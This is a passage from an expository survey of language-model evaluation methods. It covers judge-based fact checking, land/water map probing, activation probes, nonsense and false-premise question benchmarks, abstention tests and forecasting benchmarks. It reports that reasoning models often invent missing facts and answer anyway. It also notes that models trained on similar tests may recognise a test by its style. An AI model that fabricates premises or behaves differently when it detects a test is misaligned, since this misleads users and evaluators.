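A statement that the documents don't support is not necessarily false. Across all 20 models, the judge found 11.5% of statements contradicted and 24.2% neither supported nor contradicted. For example, one model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat. The retrieved passages mentioned only Kolkata, but Rajarhat is a locality of Kolkata, so the statement may well be right. In other cases, the fact may be in the collected documents but not in the ten passages the search returned, or on a web page that nobody collected.

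Precision can only be given as a range, because the documents left some statements open, neither supporting nor contradicting them. For GPT-5.4, the documents supported 84.4% of statements and contradicted 6.7%. If the judge made no mistakes, the share of true statements was between 84.4% and 93.3%. For Gemma 3 4B, the range is 28% to 82%, which is so wide that it is almost useless. However, a model with that many contradicted statements probably got many of the open ones wrong too.

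Giordano and Razniewski measured the judge's mistakes with two control sets. They submitted 7,479 facts taken from the Wikipedia articles as if a model had produced them, and the judge accepted 91.5%. They also took facts from Wikipedia and replaced the object of each with one from another subject, which makes most of them false. The judge accepted 2.2% of the altered facts.

With both rates, a tester can correct an observed score. Let *t* be the true share of correct statements, *a* the rate at which the judge accepts true ones and *b* the rate at which it accepts false ones. Then

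observed share = *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*, so *t* = (observed share − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

An observed precision of 70% gives a corrected precision of (0.70 − 0.022)/(0.915 − 0.022) ≈ 0.76. The corrected figure is higher because the judge rejects more true statements than it accepts false ones.

The correction assumes that the model's true statements are as easy to confirm as the control facts, and its false ones as easy to reject. Both assumptions may be wrong. For GPT-5 Nano, the formula gives an impossible precision of 101%, because the observed precision of 92.8% is higher than the rate at which the judge accepted known facts. This is probably because GPT-5 Nano produced only about four statements per subject, presumably basic ones that many passages confirm.

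The opposite happens with facts from the wider web. When Giordano and Razniewski submitted all their reference facts, from Wikipedia and the web together, the judge accepted only 64.1%. They blame passages the search missed and web facts that were noisy or off topic. With 0.641 in place of 0.915, an observed 70% would be corrected to 110%. So the right value of *a* depends on which true statements a model makes, and a model that states obscure facts will look less accurate than it is.

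The 2.2% is probably too low for real errors. An object borrowed from another subject is usually far from the correct answer, while models make near misses, such as calling the Belgian photographer Marie-Françoise Plissart French. If the judge accepted 10% of near misses, an observed 70% would imply a true figure of about 74%. It would be better to have people mark a random sample of the tested model's own statements and estimate both rates from those marks. When Giordano and Razniewski compared the judge with human markers, the two agreed on 84 of 100 statements for precision and 75 of 100 for recall.

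### Questions generated from a map

A language model can also write the questions. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) had models turn documents such as a textbook into test questions with answers. The resulting model rankings closely matched those from human-written questions, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Accuracy scores matched less well, at 0.74. The method takes little human effort, but each question still depends on a sentence that somebody wrote.

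A map supplies questions about places that nobody has written about. In August 2025 a blogger called henry published the best-known example, *how does a blind model see the earth*. The test asks the model about points on a grid of latitude and longitude, usually 2 degrees apart, each in a separate conversation. The prompt gives the coordinates and tells the model to reply with one word, "Land" or "Water". Where the provider reveals token probabilities, henry rescaled those of the two words to add up to 1. For other models, henry usually asked four times and used the share of "Land" answers. Each point becomes one pixel of a world map, coloured by the probability of land.

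Larger models produced much better maps. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, the model with 500 million parameters marked land everywhere. The next model, three times as large, put land in the northeast and little in the southwest. At 7 billion parameters, the Americas and Oceania appeared as smooth blobs separate from Eurasia, and larger versions added a recognisable Africa and South America. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and GPT-4.1 produced detailed maps, but GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest version of GPT-4.1, did much worse.

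Factors other than size also mattered. A Qwen 2.5 model with extra training for programming produced a much worse map than the ordinary model built on the same base. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, did worse than Llama 3.1 with 70 billion.

Henry chose to look at the maps rather than grade them, but viewers can judge the same map differently. Henry found the Gemini maps hard to make sense of, while Willison (2025), in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, picked out the Gemini 2.5 Flash map as one of the better results.

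Grading them is not hard. A 2-degree grid has 90 rows and 180 columns, or 16,200 points, and any digital map of coastlines supplies the answer key. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so the points there stand for much less area. A point at latitude *φ* represents an area proportional to cos *φ*. At 61 degrees that is about half as much as at the equator, and at 89 degrees about a fifty-seventh. With *c*ᵢ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

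accuracy = Σ *c*ᵢ cos *φ*ᵢ / Σ cos *φ*ᵢ.

Water covers about 71% of the globe, so a baseline that always answers "water" scores 71%. Without area weights it would score about two thirds, because the grid gives Antarctica far too many points. The smallest Qwen model, which labels every point as land, would score 29%. A model with a weighted accuracy of 90% removes 19 of the baseline's 29 percentage points of error, or about 66%.

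The Brier score suits the maps even better because they consist of probabilities. Stating a 29% chance of land everywhere gives a baseline score of 0.29 × 0.71 ≈ 0.21.

A harder baseline to beat is to answer "land" only in the latitude bands that are mostly land, such as the far north of Eurasia and America and the interior of Antarctica, which by a rough count would reach 75%. A tester should also report accuracy near coastlines separately, because most of the 16,200 points lie deep inside an ocean or a continent, where even a crude map is right. Neighbouring points tend to be right or wrong together, so the real margin of error is several times wider than the formula for independent questions gives.

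There is no list of these questions for a developer to train on, and shifting the grid by half a degree gives a new set. But the answers all come from one map, so a developer who suspected that the test mattered could easily generate training data from it. Henry thought GPT-4.1's map was good enough to suggest that OpenAI had already trained it on some kind of synthetic geographical data.

### Do smooth errors speak against rote memory?

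Henry argued that the small models' maps could not come from memorised places. Text mentions cities far more often than wilderness, so a model that had memorised individual places should show spikes of land around those places. The maps showed broad ellipses instead, and henry concluded that the models had some notion of distance and of continents. Henry added that the question itself is very unlikely to occur in training text.

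A reader of the post objected that coordinates are plentiful there. GeoNames, OpenStreetMap, public shoreline databases and Wikipedia's articles on places are full of them. On this view, the maps show only which geographical patterns a model retained from tables of numbers.

The smoothness rules out less than henry supposed. A model that had stored the coordinates of a few thousand towns and answered "land" for any point near one of them would also produce a smooth map. The ellipses count against the lookup of exact points, but not against memory combined with interpolation, which means filling in a gap from the cases around it. Interpolation is good enough for tracking, because if a sea covered central Kazakhstan, there would be no towns there to list, and this model would answer "water".

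Truong and colleagues tested for memorised tables more directly. They gave 14 models a city's name and latitude and asked for its longitude. A model that had memorised GeoNames records would often come within a tenth of a degree. On average, the models did so 8.3% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 12.4% of the time. When asked which place lies at given coordinates, the models named the right country in 59–97% of cases, the right province in 26–73% and the right city in only 1–23%. These results fit coarse knowledge of geography much better than a memorised table.

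They also shifted the coordinates at random by up to about a kilometre and found that accuracy barely changed, which they take as further evidence against memorisation. This test is weaker than it looks, because a kilometre hardly ever moves a point into another country, and city accuracy was only 6–9% to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

The models plainly take shortcuts in some cases. The map from one mid-sized Qwen model shows a cross along the points whose latitude and longitude are the same number, though the globe has no such feature. The digits themselves must have influenced the answers there.

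Interpolation should also fail when knowing a place's label doesn't help to locate the one next door, and in one case it did. The service what3words gives every small square of the globe a three-word label unrelated to those of its neighbours. A commenter gave GPT-5 the label of a spot in Westminster, in central London, and the model answered that it was probably sea, even with web search turned on.

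Another commenter tried the same procedure on the Mandelbrot set, the set of complex numbers *c* for which the sequence *z* → *z*² + *c*, starting from zero, stays bounded. Plotted on a plane, the set forms an intricate shape. The commenter asked GPT-4o about one number at a time, allowed only a 1 or a 0 as the answer, and coloured the points as henry had. The picture was poor and showed little more than vertical bars that lined up with the larger parts of the shape.

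The definition must have appeared many times in GPT-4o's training text, and anyone can apply it with a pocket calculator. But applying it takes repeated steps, which a one-token answer leaves no room to write out. The failure suggests that GPT-4o succeeds with land and water mainly because of geographical information from that text, rather than a general skill at working out which side of a boundary a point lies on. This partly supports the objectors, but it does not show that the information takes the form of a table. The result also comes from a single model, and an earlier prompt with slightly different wording produced a better picture.

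All these maps probably understate what the models know. Most people could sketch Africa but could not tell whether 15° N, 12° E is dry land. In 2023, one commenter asked GPT-4 to draw countries with a simple graphics program, and some of the outlines showed more geographical knowledge than the grid of coordinates did.

### A temperature for every place

Whether a point is land or water is a yes-or-no question, and large regions are easy. Questions based on weather records have numerical answers, so they can show how far off a model is. In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the average July air temperature in 1991–2020 at 15,395 land points on a 1-degree grid. They asked each model ten times per point, averaged the answers, and compared the result with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical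 model.

GPT-5 had the smallest typical error (root mean squared error), at 3.5 °C. Most models fell between 3 and 6 °C. The worst, at 10.2 °C, was a model specially trained on climate texts. Much of the variation in temperature follows latitude, so a rule based on latitude alone would also do fairly well and is the right baseline for these errors.

GPT-5's errors grew with altitude. It was typically off by 1.9 °C below 500 metres and by more than 11 °C above 2,500 metres, where its answers were nearly always too warm. A model would produce this pattern if it inferred temperature from the surrounding region and adjusted too little for altitude.

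The prompts named the nearest town, region and country and gave the coordinates. When Kuznetsov and colleagues left the names out, errors rose by 27% on average, and GPT-5 mini's error rose from 3.7 to 5.6 °C. Much of the models' accuracy therefore comes from what people have written about named places.

Kuznetsov and colleagues then asked how much each point had warmed between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96 °C, close to the 1.05 °C in the records, but across places they had almost no correlation with the recorded warming. In the terms used for the Brier score, GPT-5 had almost no resolution, which a question about the global mean alone would not have revealed.

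### Reading coordinates from inside the model

All these tests examine a model's outputs. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama 2 models and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the activations. They chose the weights using some of the places and tested the probe on others.

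Gurnee and Tegmark reported R², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average location. It is 0 for that baseline and 1 for perfect predictions. For the largest Llama 2 model, R² was 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. They kept only places whose English Wikipedia page had at least 5,000 views in three years, so 0.91 describes fairly well-known places. The blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) repeated the experiment with a Llama 3 model and positions on a globe, and reported an average error of 535 miles. This average understates the error across all the places, because it excludes about 7,000 that the model could not assign to the right country.

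Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the activations might record only which country a place is in, with the probe supplying the geography because it was fitted to the true coordinates of other places in that country. To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe, then tested it on that country. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to a given place's true position than that place's own prediction was, which would be 50% by chance. For the largest model, this error rose from 7% to 16% when countries were left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the model itself represents the geography.

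Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the simpler explanation with word vectors. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers, here 300, that summarises which other words a word tends to occur with. He averaged the vectors of the words in each place name, which requires no language model. He also used entity vectors, each of which summarises the words around links to one Wikipedia article, so places with the same name have separate vectors. He fitted the same kind of probe to both types of vector, using Gurnee and Tegmark's places.

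| Input to the probe | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Activations of Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Activations of Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

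Word associations alone account for about half of the variation. For example, the vectors for eastern places are closer to British spellings, and those for western places are closer to the names of American universities. Knowing the country accounts for most of the rest. Assigning every place the average position of its true country gives an R² of 0.96, better than any of the models. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, the predictions from every kind of input were worse than guessing the average location.

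He does not conclude that language models lack a map, and his results are consistent with one. Llama-2-7B's typical error was less than a third of the entity vectors' error, even though the entity vectors were matched to the right article in advance. But a high R² is poor evidence for a map, because country membership alone is enough to produce it. Accuracy within countries is better evidence, and Llama-2-7B was only slightly ahead of the entity vectors on that measure.

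Longitude is circular, so 179° east and 179° west are neighbours. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) tested whether a model's internal vectors reflect this, and found a correlation of 0.93 with true longitude in an analysis that treated longitude as circular.

Text seems to convey location better than pictures do. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, fitted probes to models that process photographs. The average R² was mostly below 0.3 for models trained on images alone and above 0.4 for the larger models trained on images with text, reaching 0.8 for landmarks. A 600-million-parameter model that learned from captions outperformed a 7-billion-parameter image-only model trained on the same collection.

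A probe is trained on the true coordinates, so its success shows that the model's activations vary with location, though the model's answers may not vary with it. To find out whether a model uses such information, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark did this for time, using a single unit in Llama-2-7B whose activity rose with the release date of songs, films and books. When they fixed the unit's activity at different values, the model's prediction for the decade of a famous work changed.

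## Questions that make no sense or rest on a false premise

Whether a point on a map is land or water always has a right answer, so a model isn't penalized for always answering. Other questions have no right answer because they are senseless or assume something false. A model should object to these questions if its outputs track the world, but will answer them anyway if it merely continues a familiar pattern of question and answer. BeQu tested this on a small scale with invented names, but the argument about such questions began with a magazine essay in 2022.

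### Hofstadter and Bender's questions

In June 2022, Douglas Hofstadter described in *The Economist* some questions that he and his colleague David Bender had asked OpenAI's GPT-3. *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (Sejnowski, 2022) reprinted the essay. GPT-3 gave the world record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes. It gave October 2016 as the date when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. It answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. When asked why the number of President Obama's friends is not prime, it replied that Obama himself "is not a prime number".

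Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He thought it had no concepts, only a huge amount of absorbed text, and that people missed this because they asked questions whose answers were in that text. He has since changed his mind about such systems.

The questions are faulty in different ways. Eggs do not eat, so the breakfast question makes no sense. The bridge question makes sense but assumes a journey that never happened. The Channel question is barely faulty, since a Sudanese refugee walked almost the whole length of the Channel Tunnel in 2015.

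GPT-3's answers also have a less damning explanation. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and in most text an answer follows a question. If Hofstadter and Bender asked all their questions in one session, each absurd answer also became part of the text GPT-3 was continuing, which made another absurd answer more likely. The essay gives neither the full prompt nor the settings, so nobody can check this explanation.

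### What GPT-3 did when told to expect nonsense

A LessWrong user called rictic tried a prompt that told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about things that had actually happened. Willison's *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions* reproduces the prompt. Before each question, rictic flipped a coin to decide whether to ask a real question or a senseless one, and published the first and only run. GPT-3 reliably separated Hofstadter and Bender's questions from the real ones.

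Sejnowski got the same effect by adding one line to a prompt. Without that line, GPT-3 gave the Channel record as 10 hours and 33 minutes and said the bridge was moved in 1978. Both answers differ from the ones Hofstadter got, which suggests that GPT-3 was guessing. When told to answer "Nonsense" to questions that make no sense, it rejected both questions and still answered correctly that the 1992 Olympics were in Barcelona. Another prompt extended the instruction to questions with no clear answer and asked for reasons. GPT-3 then rejected "How tall is an ant?", saying that ants come in many sizes. That is true, but a helpful person would have given a range.

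Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was rejecting anything unusual, whether or not it made sense. He also thought rictic's prompt was ambiguous, because "yo be real" is a natural reply to a sensible question that nobody could be expected to answer. His own prompt therefore offered three options, with an example of each: the answer, "I don't know" for meaningful questions GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense.

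Davis published all 25 replies. GPT-3 answered seven questions and got five right. It replied "I don't know" to 14 and "yo be real" to four. Three of those four questions made sense. One was whether there are as many muses as planets (there are nine muses and eight planets), and another was whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. The fourth was a request for the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster, so "yo be real" was an appropriate reply. GPT-3 also replied "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*.

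Davis concluded that GPT-3 separated the three categories better than chance but not reliably. His suspicion that it rejected questions for being odd was only partly right. It sometimes did, but when asked whether Lady Gaga's lawyer owns a Schnauzer, it sensibly replied that it did not know. GPT-3 rejected three of about two dozen meaningful questions. Because hardly any of the 25 questions should have been rejected, the test measured how often GPT-3 wrongly rejects questions and could show very little about how well it detects nonsense.

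Davis also ran some of the questions with rictic's exact prompt. GPT-3 still rejected the same ones, but it gave wrong answers where it had previously replied "I don't know". A prompt that leaves out a reasonable reply can therefore understate how well a model identifies questions it can't answer.

### Why announcing the nonsense makes the task easier

One reader of rictic's post raised a different objection, that the announcement accounts for much of the result. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model needs strong evidence to treat a question as nonsense. An announcement makes nonsense likely before the model has read the question.

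Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, puts a number on the difference:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the question is nonsense than if it is sensible. Being 80% sure that a question is nonsense means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose that with the announcement, the model's starting probability that a question is nonsense is one third, or odds of 1 to 2. Reaching 80% then requires a likelihood ratio of 4 ÷ ½ = 8. If the starting probability without the announcement is 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999, the required ratio is 4 × 9,999, or about 40,000. Both starting probabilities are guesses, but the two ratios would still be very different under other plausible guesses.

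Some nonsense questions can be spotted by a crude cue, such as the appearance together of "prime number" and "Obama", which come from subjects that rarely meet in one sentence. Suppose such a clash of vocabulary occurs in 80% of nonsense questions and 10% of sensible ones. In a test where a third of the questions are nonsense, 80% of the questions with a clash are nonsense. In ordinary use, where one question in 10,000 is nonsense, the figure is 0.08%, and a model that relied on this cue would reject about 1,250 good questions for each bad one it caught. To get back to 80%, the model would need evidence about 40,000 times as likely to occur with a nonsense question as with a sensible one. Someone who knows how wide a bridge is and how large a country is has far stronger evidence than that that nobody carried Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, so she can reject a question about it without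 being warned that some questions are nonsense.

Objecting to an absurd question without a warning is much better evidence that a model's output depends on the question's meaning than objecting after a warning. Failing to object is weaker evidence of the opposite than Hofstadter thought, because the model may lack the relevant information, or may have it and answer in the usual way regardless. Running the same questions again with a warning helps distinguish these cases. The main score should come from the run without a warning, and the second run shows how much of the failure an instruction can fix.

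The test should also give the model no sign that nonsense questions are common, even if the test set contains many. If the tester asks each question in a new conversation, without mentioning that some are faulty, the model has no information about the mix, and the tester can include as many faulty questions as the statistics require. Asking them all in one conversation would reveal the mix after the first few. Even separate conversations don't help if developers have trained the model on similar tests, because the model may then be able to detect the test from a question's style alone.

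### BullshitBench

Current models seldom fall for questions as obviously absurd as what eggs eat for breakfast. Peter Gostev (petergpt on GitHub) made a harder test by writing nonsense questions in professional language. *BullshitBench v2* (2026) contains 100 of them, 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. He used 13 techniques to write them, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it does not belong. One legal question, for example, is about the "fiduciary intensity" of passages in a board resolution, but fiduciary intensity is not a legal concept.

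Three judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade every response. A response gets 2 points for clear pushback (rejecting the premise), 1 for a partial challenge (raising problems but going along with the premise anyway), and 0 for accepting the nonsense. The final score is the average across the judges.

Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting in early 2026. The share of responses with clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude models took the top eleven places. In May, Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5.

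| Model | Clear pushback | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | Arena |
| Qwen 3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 78% | Arena |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | 67% | Arena |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | Arena |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | Arena |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | Arena |
| GPT-5.5 chat | 34% | Gostev |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | Arena |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% | Arena |

According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted at least half of the nonsense before late 2025. The rate of clear pushback then rose rapidly for Anthropic's models, from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Sonnet 4.6, but fell for Google's between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 chat fully accepted 27 of the 100 questions. It also accepted 27 of the 55 general questions in the first version, nearly half, and clearly rejected only eight. The percentages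 therefore depend heavily on the kind of nonsense and do not measure how models handle nonsense in general.

The main criticism is that the grades combine whether a model notices the nonsense with whether it refuses to answer as if the question made sense. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* examines 8,000 published responses and the instructions to the judges, who are told to give zero to a response that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then offered a definition and built a scoring framework on it. All three judges gave this response zero, the same score as for a model that noticed nothing.

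Such cases are fairly uncommon. A search for phrases like "not a real concept" matched 194 of the 3,242 responses in the bottom grade, about 6%. Moving those responses up one grade would raise OpenAI's average from 0.769 to 0.782 and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364, leaving the gap between them almost unchanged. The search misses doubts worded differently, so 6% may be too low. A wider search that included words like "metaphor" and "analogy" matched 25%, but those words were more common in the bottom grade than in the top one, so they are poor evidence that a model detected a problem with the question.

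Length may affect the grades too. Across 25 comparisons of the same model at different reasoning settings, more reasoning raised the score in eight, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in six. More reasoning tended to make Claude's responses shorter and other models' responses longer. Scores tended to fall where responses grew, but the correlation was −0.38, so changes in length account for only about a seventh of the variation in score changes. A long answer may also deserve its low grade. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro rejected the premise of one legal question, but with reasoning it called the question "magnificent" and answered it. The *Critique* presents this as deeper understanding that the grading missed, but it looks more like the failure Gostev set out to measure.

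The three judges grade differently. Gemini used the middle grade for only 5% of responses, against 22% for Claude and 19% for GPT-5.2. The GPT judge scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher on average than the other two judges did. These differences could reorder models with similar scores, but they are too small to explain a gap between 91% and 37%.

Whether the grading is right depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to protect users, one clause of doubt is not enough for a patient who asks about an imaginary syndrome and receives a treatment plan, as the *Critique* concedes. If the purpose is to measure whether outputs track reality, the doubt should count, because it is a part of the output that depends on the facts. The *Critique* proposes separate marks for noticing the problem and for telling the user clearly, which would serve both purposes.

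A more serious weakness for measuring whether outputs track reality is that all 100 questions are nonsense. A program that replied "That question makes no sense" to everything would score 100%. Sonnet 4.6's score of 91% therefore doesn't show how often it objects to sensible questions that use the same jargon.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of training models to reason

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, included questions of both kinds. They combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, alongside answerable ones. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups, which partly overlap:

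- the answer is unknown to anyone;
- the question assumes something false;
- the answer has changed since the model's training cutoff;
- the answer is a matter of opinion;
- the question leaves out a necessary fact;
- the user's intention is unclear.

A typical question with a missing fact is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the datasets by taking existing mathematics and science questions and deleting everything before the final sentence. They counted any response without a definite answer as an abstention, whether it was "I don't know", an objection to the false assumption or a request for the missing fact. The judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the same labels as human markers on 88% of a sample.

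The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Across 20 models, recall ranged from almost perfect on a dataset of known unknowns to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger Llama models did barely better than small ones.

Surprisingly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained less after being trained to write out their reasoning before answering. They tested two such reasoning models: a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek R1, and s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24% on average compared with the original models, including in mathematics and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy most. When a question left out a necessary fact, the reasoning models often made one up and solved the problem anyway. Giving s1.1 more tokens for reasoning raised its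 accuracy, but its abstention stayed level or got worse.

The reasoning often contained doubts that were absent from the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this is because training on problems with checkable solutions rewards definite answers and never rewards saying that no answer exists. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can recognise a flawed question internally and still fail to abstain. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many more unwarranted abstentions, much as rictic's prompt had helped GPT-3. Kirichenko and colleagues think the prompt doesn't fix the underlying lack of reasoning about uncertainty, but the improvement does show that part of the shortfall comes from elicitation.

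They concentrate on recall because precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, was generally high. But precision depends on the mix of questions. If a model abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones, its precision is 92% when half of the questions are unanswerable, but only 11% when one in a hundred is. The rate of abstention on answerable questions, 5% in this example, is therefore more useful to report than precision.

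Newer open models have the same problem. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on AbstentionBench and on QuestBench, which removes one quantity from school mathematics problems. Although the prompt warned that information might be missing, every reasoning model abstained less reliably than human volunteers. The gap between answering and abstaining performance was also much larger than in the ordinary versions of the same models. The models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but kept reasoning anyway. The human comparison is rough because it uses 83 people and only 24 questions, and the volunteers first saw examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions.

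Training can correct much of this. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping once their reasoning had established whether anything was missing. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, with little effect on answerable questions. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied answerable problems that are too hard for the model. They gave partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. On problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, their most cautious model gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training, and its rate of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. With standard training methods, however, the same reward could produce a model that abstained on everything, which would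 rank first on a benchmark made up only of nonsense questions.

Reasoning does not always hurt larger models either. In the BullshitBench data, more reasoning slightly raised the average score for Anthropic's models and lowered it for OpenAI's and Google's. Differences in training are the most likely cause, but these results don't show which part of the training matters.

### A test with four kinds of question

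A good test needs faulty questions and sound ones that resemble each other as closely as possible. QuestBench does this by pairing each incomplete problem with the original, and *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks in a similar way for AI agents, which sometimes ought not to act. Davis's experiment suggests adding questions that are strange but sensible. A set about bridges might look like this:

| Kind | Example | Right response |
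|---|---|---|
| Senseless | When was Egypt transported across the Golden Gate Bridge? | Objects that nobody can carry a country over a bridge |
| False premise | When was the Golden Gate Bridge moved to Egypt? | Says that the bridge never moved |
| Unusual but sensible | When did London Bridge reopen in Arizona? | 1971 |
| Ordinary | When did the Golden Gate Bridge open? | 1937 |

The London Bridge question matters most. A buyer shipped the bridge's stonework to Arizona, so a model that rejects any story about a bridge being moved will get the question wrong.

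The tester asks each question in a new conversation, without a warning, and works out two rates:

- *h*, the share of faulty questions to which the model objects;
- *f*, the share of sound questions to which it objects.

These are the two rates from the definition of tracking, with "this question is faulty" as the answer *x*. The difference *h* − *f* is a convenient summary because it is zero for a model that always objects or never objects. The rate *f* is best calculated separately for unusual and ordinary questions. Suppose a model objects to 95% of faulty questions, 1% of ordinary ones and 90% of unusual ones. Its score is 0.94 when *f* comes from the ordinary questions, which looks excellent, but only 0.05 when *f* comes from the unusual ones, so Davis's suspicion would be right about that model.

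Testers should record "I don't know" separately from other replies. It is a reasonable reply to a hard but sound question, but a poor one to a question about moving Egypt, where the model should say what is wrong. Zhai, Liang and Kang argue in *Abstain-R1* that a reliable model should also explain what is missing. Grading the explanation helps to identify objections that are right only by luck. For example, a model that rejects the Egypt question because it has no record of the date has not recognized the false premise. Wrong answers to the sound questions still count as mistakes, with whatever penalty the tester has chosen.

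Ordinary questions should be by far the largest group. If a model raises no false objections in 300 of them, the tester can be 95% confident only that *f* is below about 1%. If one question in 10,000 is faulty, an *f* of 1% means about a hundred false objections for each warranted one. A few hundred faulty questions are enough to measure *h*, but showing that *f* is low enough for everyday use takes thousands of ordinary ones.

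## Questions about events that have not happened yet

The surest way to keep an answer out of a model's training data is to ask the question before anyone knows the answer. A model that answers in December can't have memorised next March's petrol price, since no text records it. It may have read a lot that is relevant to the price, and a good forecast uses that information. Testers check whether the model gives higher probabilities to events that later happen than to events that don't, usually with the Brier score.

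Even when a question is asked before the event happens, a model that finds someone else's published forecast can repeat it instead of making its own. Such forecasts already exist for many of the events in these tests.

### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that automatically collects new questions every night from nine public sources. Four are forecasting sites: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Karger and colleagues call questions from these sites market questions, although people on some of them forecast without betting money. The other five sources publish figures that change over time, such as Yahoo! Finance for share prices and ACLED for armed conflicts and protests. The program uses templates to turn these figures into dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at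 least 10% by a certain date.

Every two weeks the program draws 1,000 questions, equally from each source, and developers have 24 hours to submit their systems' forecasts. Each dataset question requires a probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The program settles dataset questions by looking up the figure when each date comes, and market questions when the site they came from announces the outcome.

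In July 2024, Karger and colleagues put 200 of the questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. Each superforecaster received 20 questions and had nine days. About halfway through, they could see and discuss one another's forecasts and reasons. Karger and colleagues scored each group's median forecast. The overall figure is the average of the two Brier scores, and lower is better.

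| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the crowd's forecast | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown it | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model in the comparison, but superforecasters did significantly better (p < 0.001). The model did better than the public on dataset questions but worse on market questions, even when its prompt included the crowd's forecast. Adding news articles made its overall score slightly worse.

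### From a clear human lead to likely parity

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) that superforecasters were still ahead of every model in October 2025. A month later, Stadie, Kang and colleagues reported in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) that a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater had equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench. The system searches the news, produces several forecasts, has a supervising model reconcile them, and then adjusts the result statistically.

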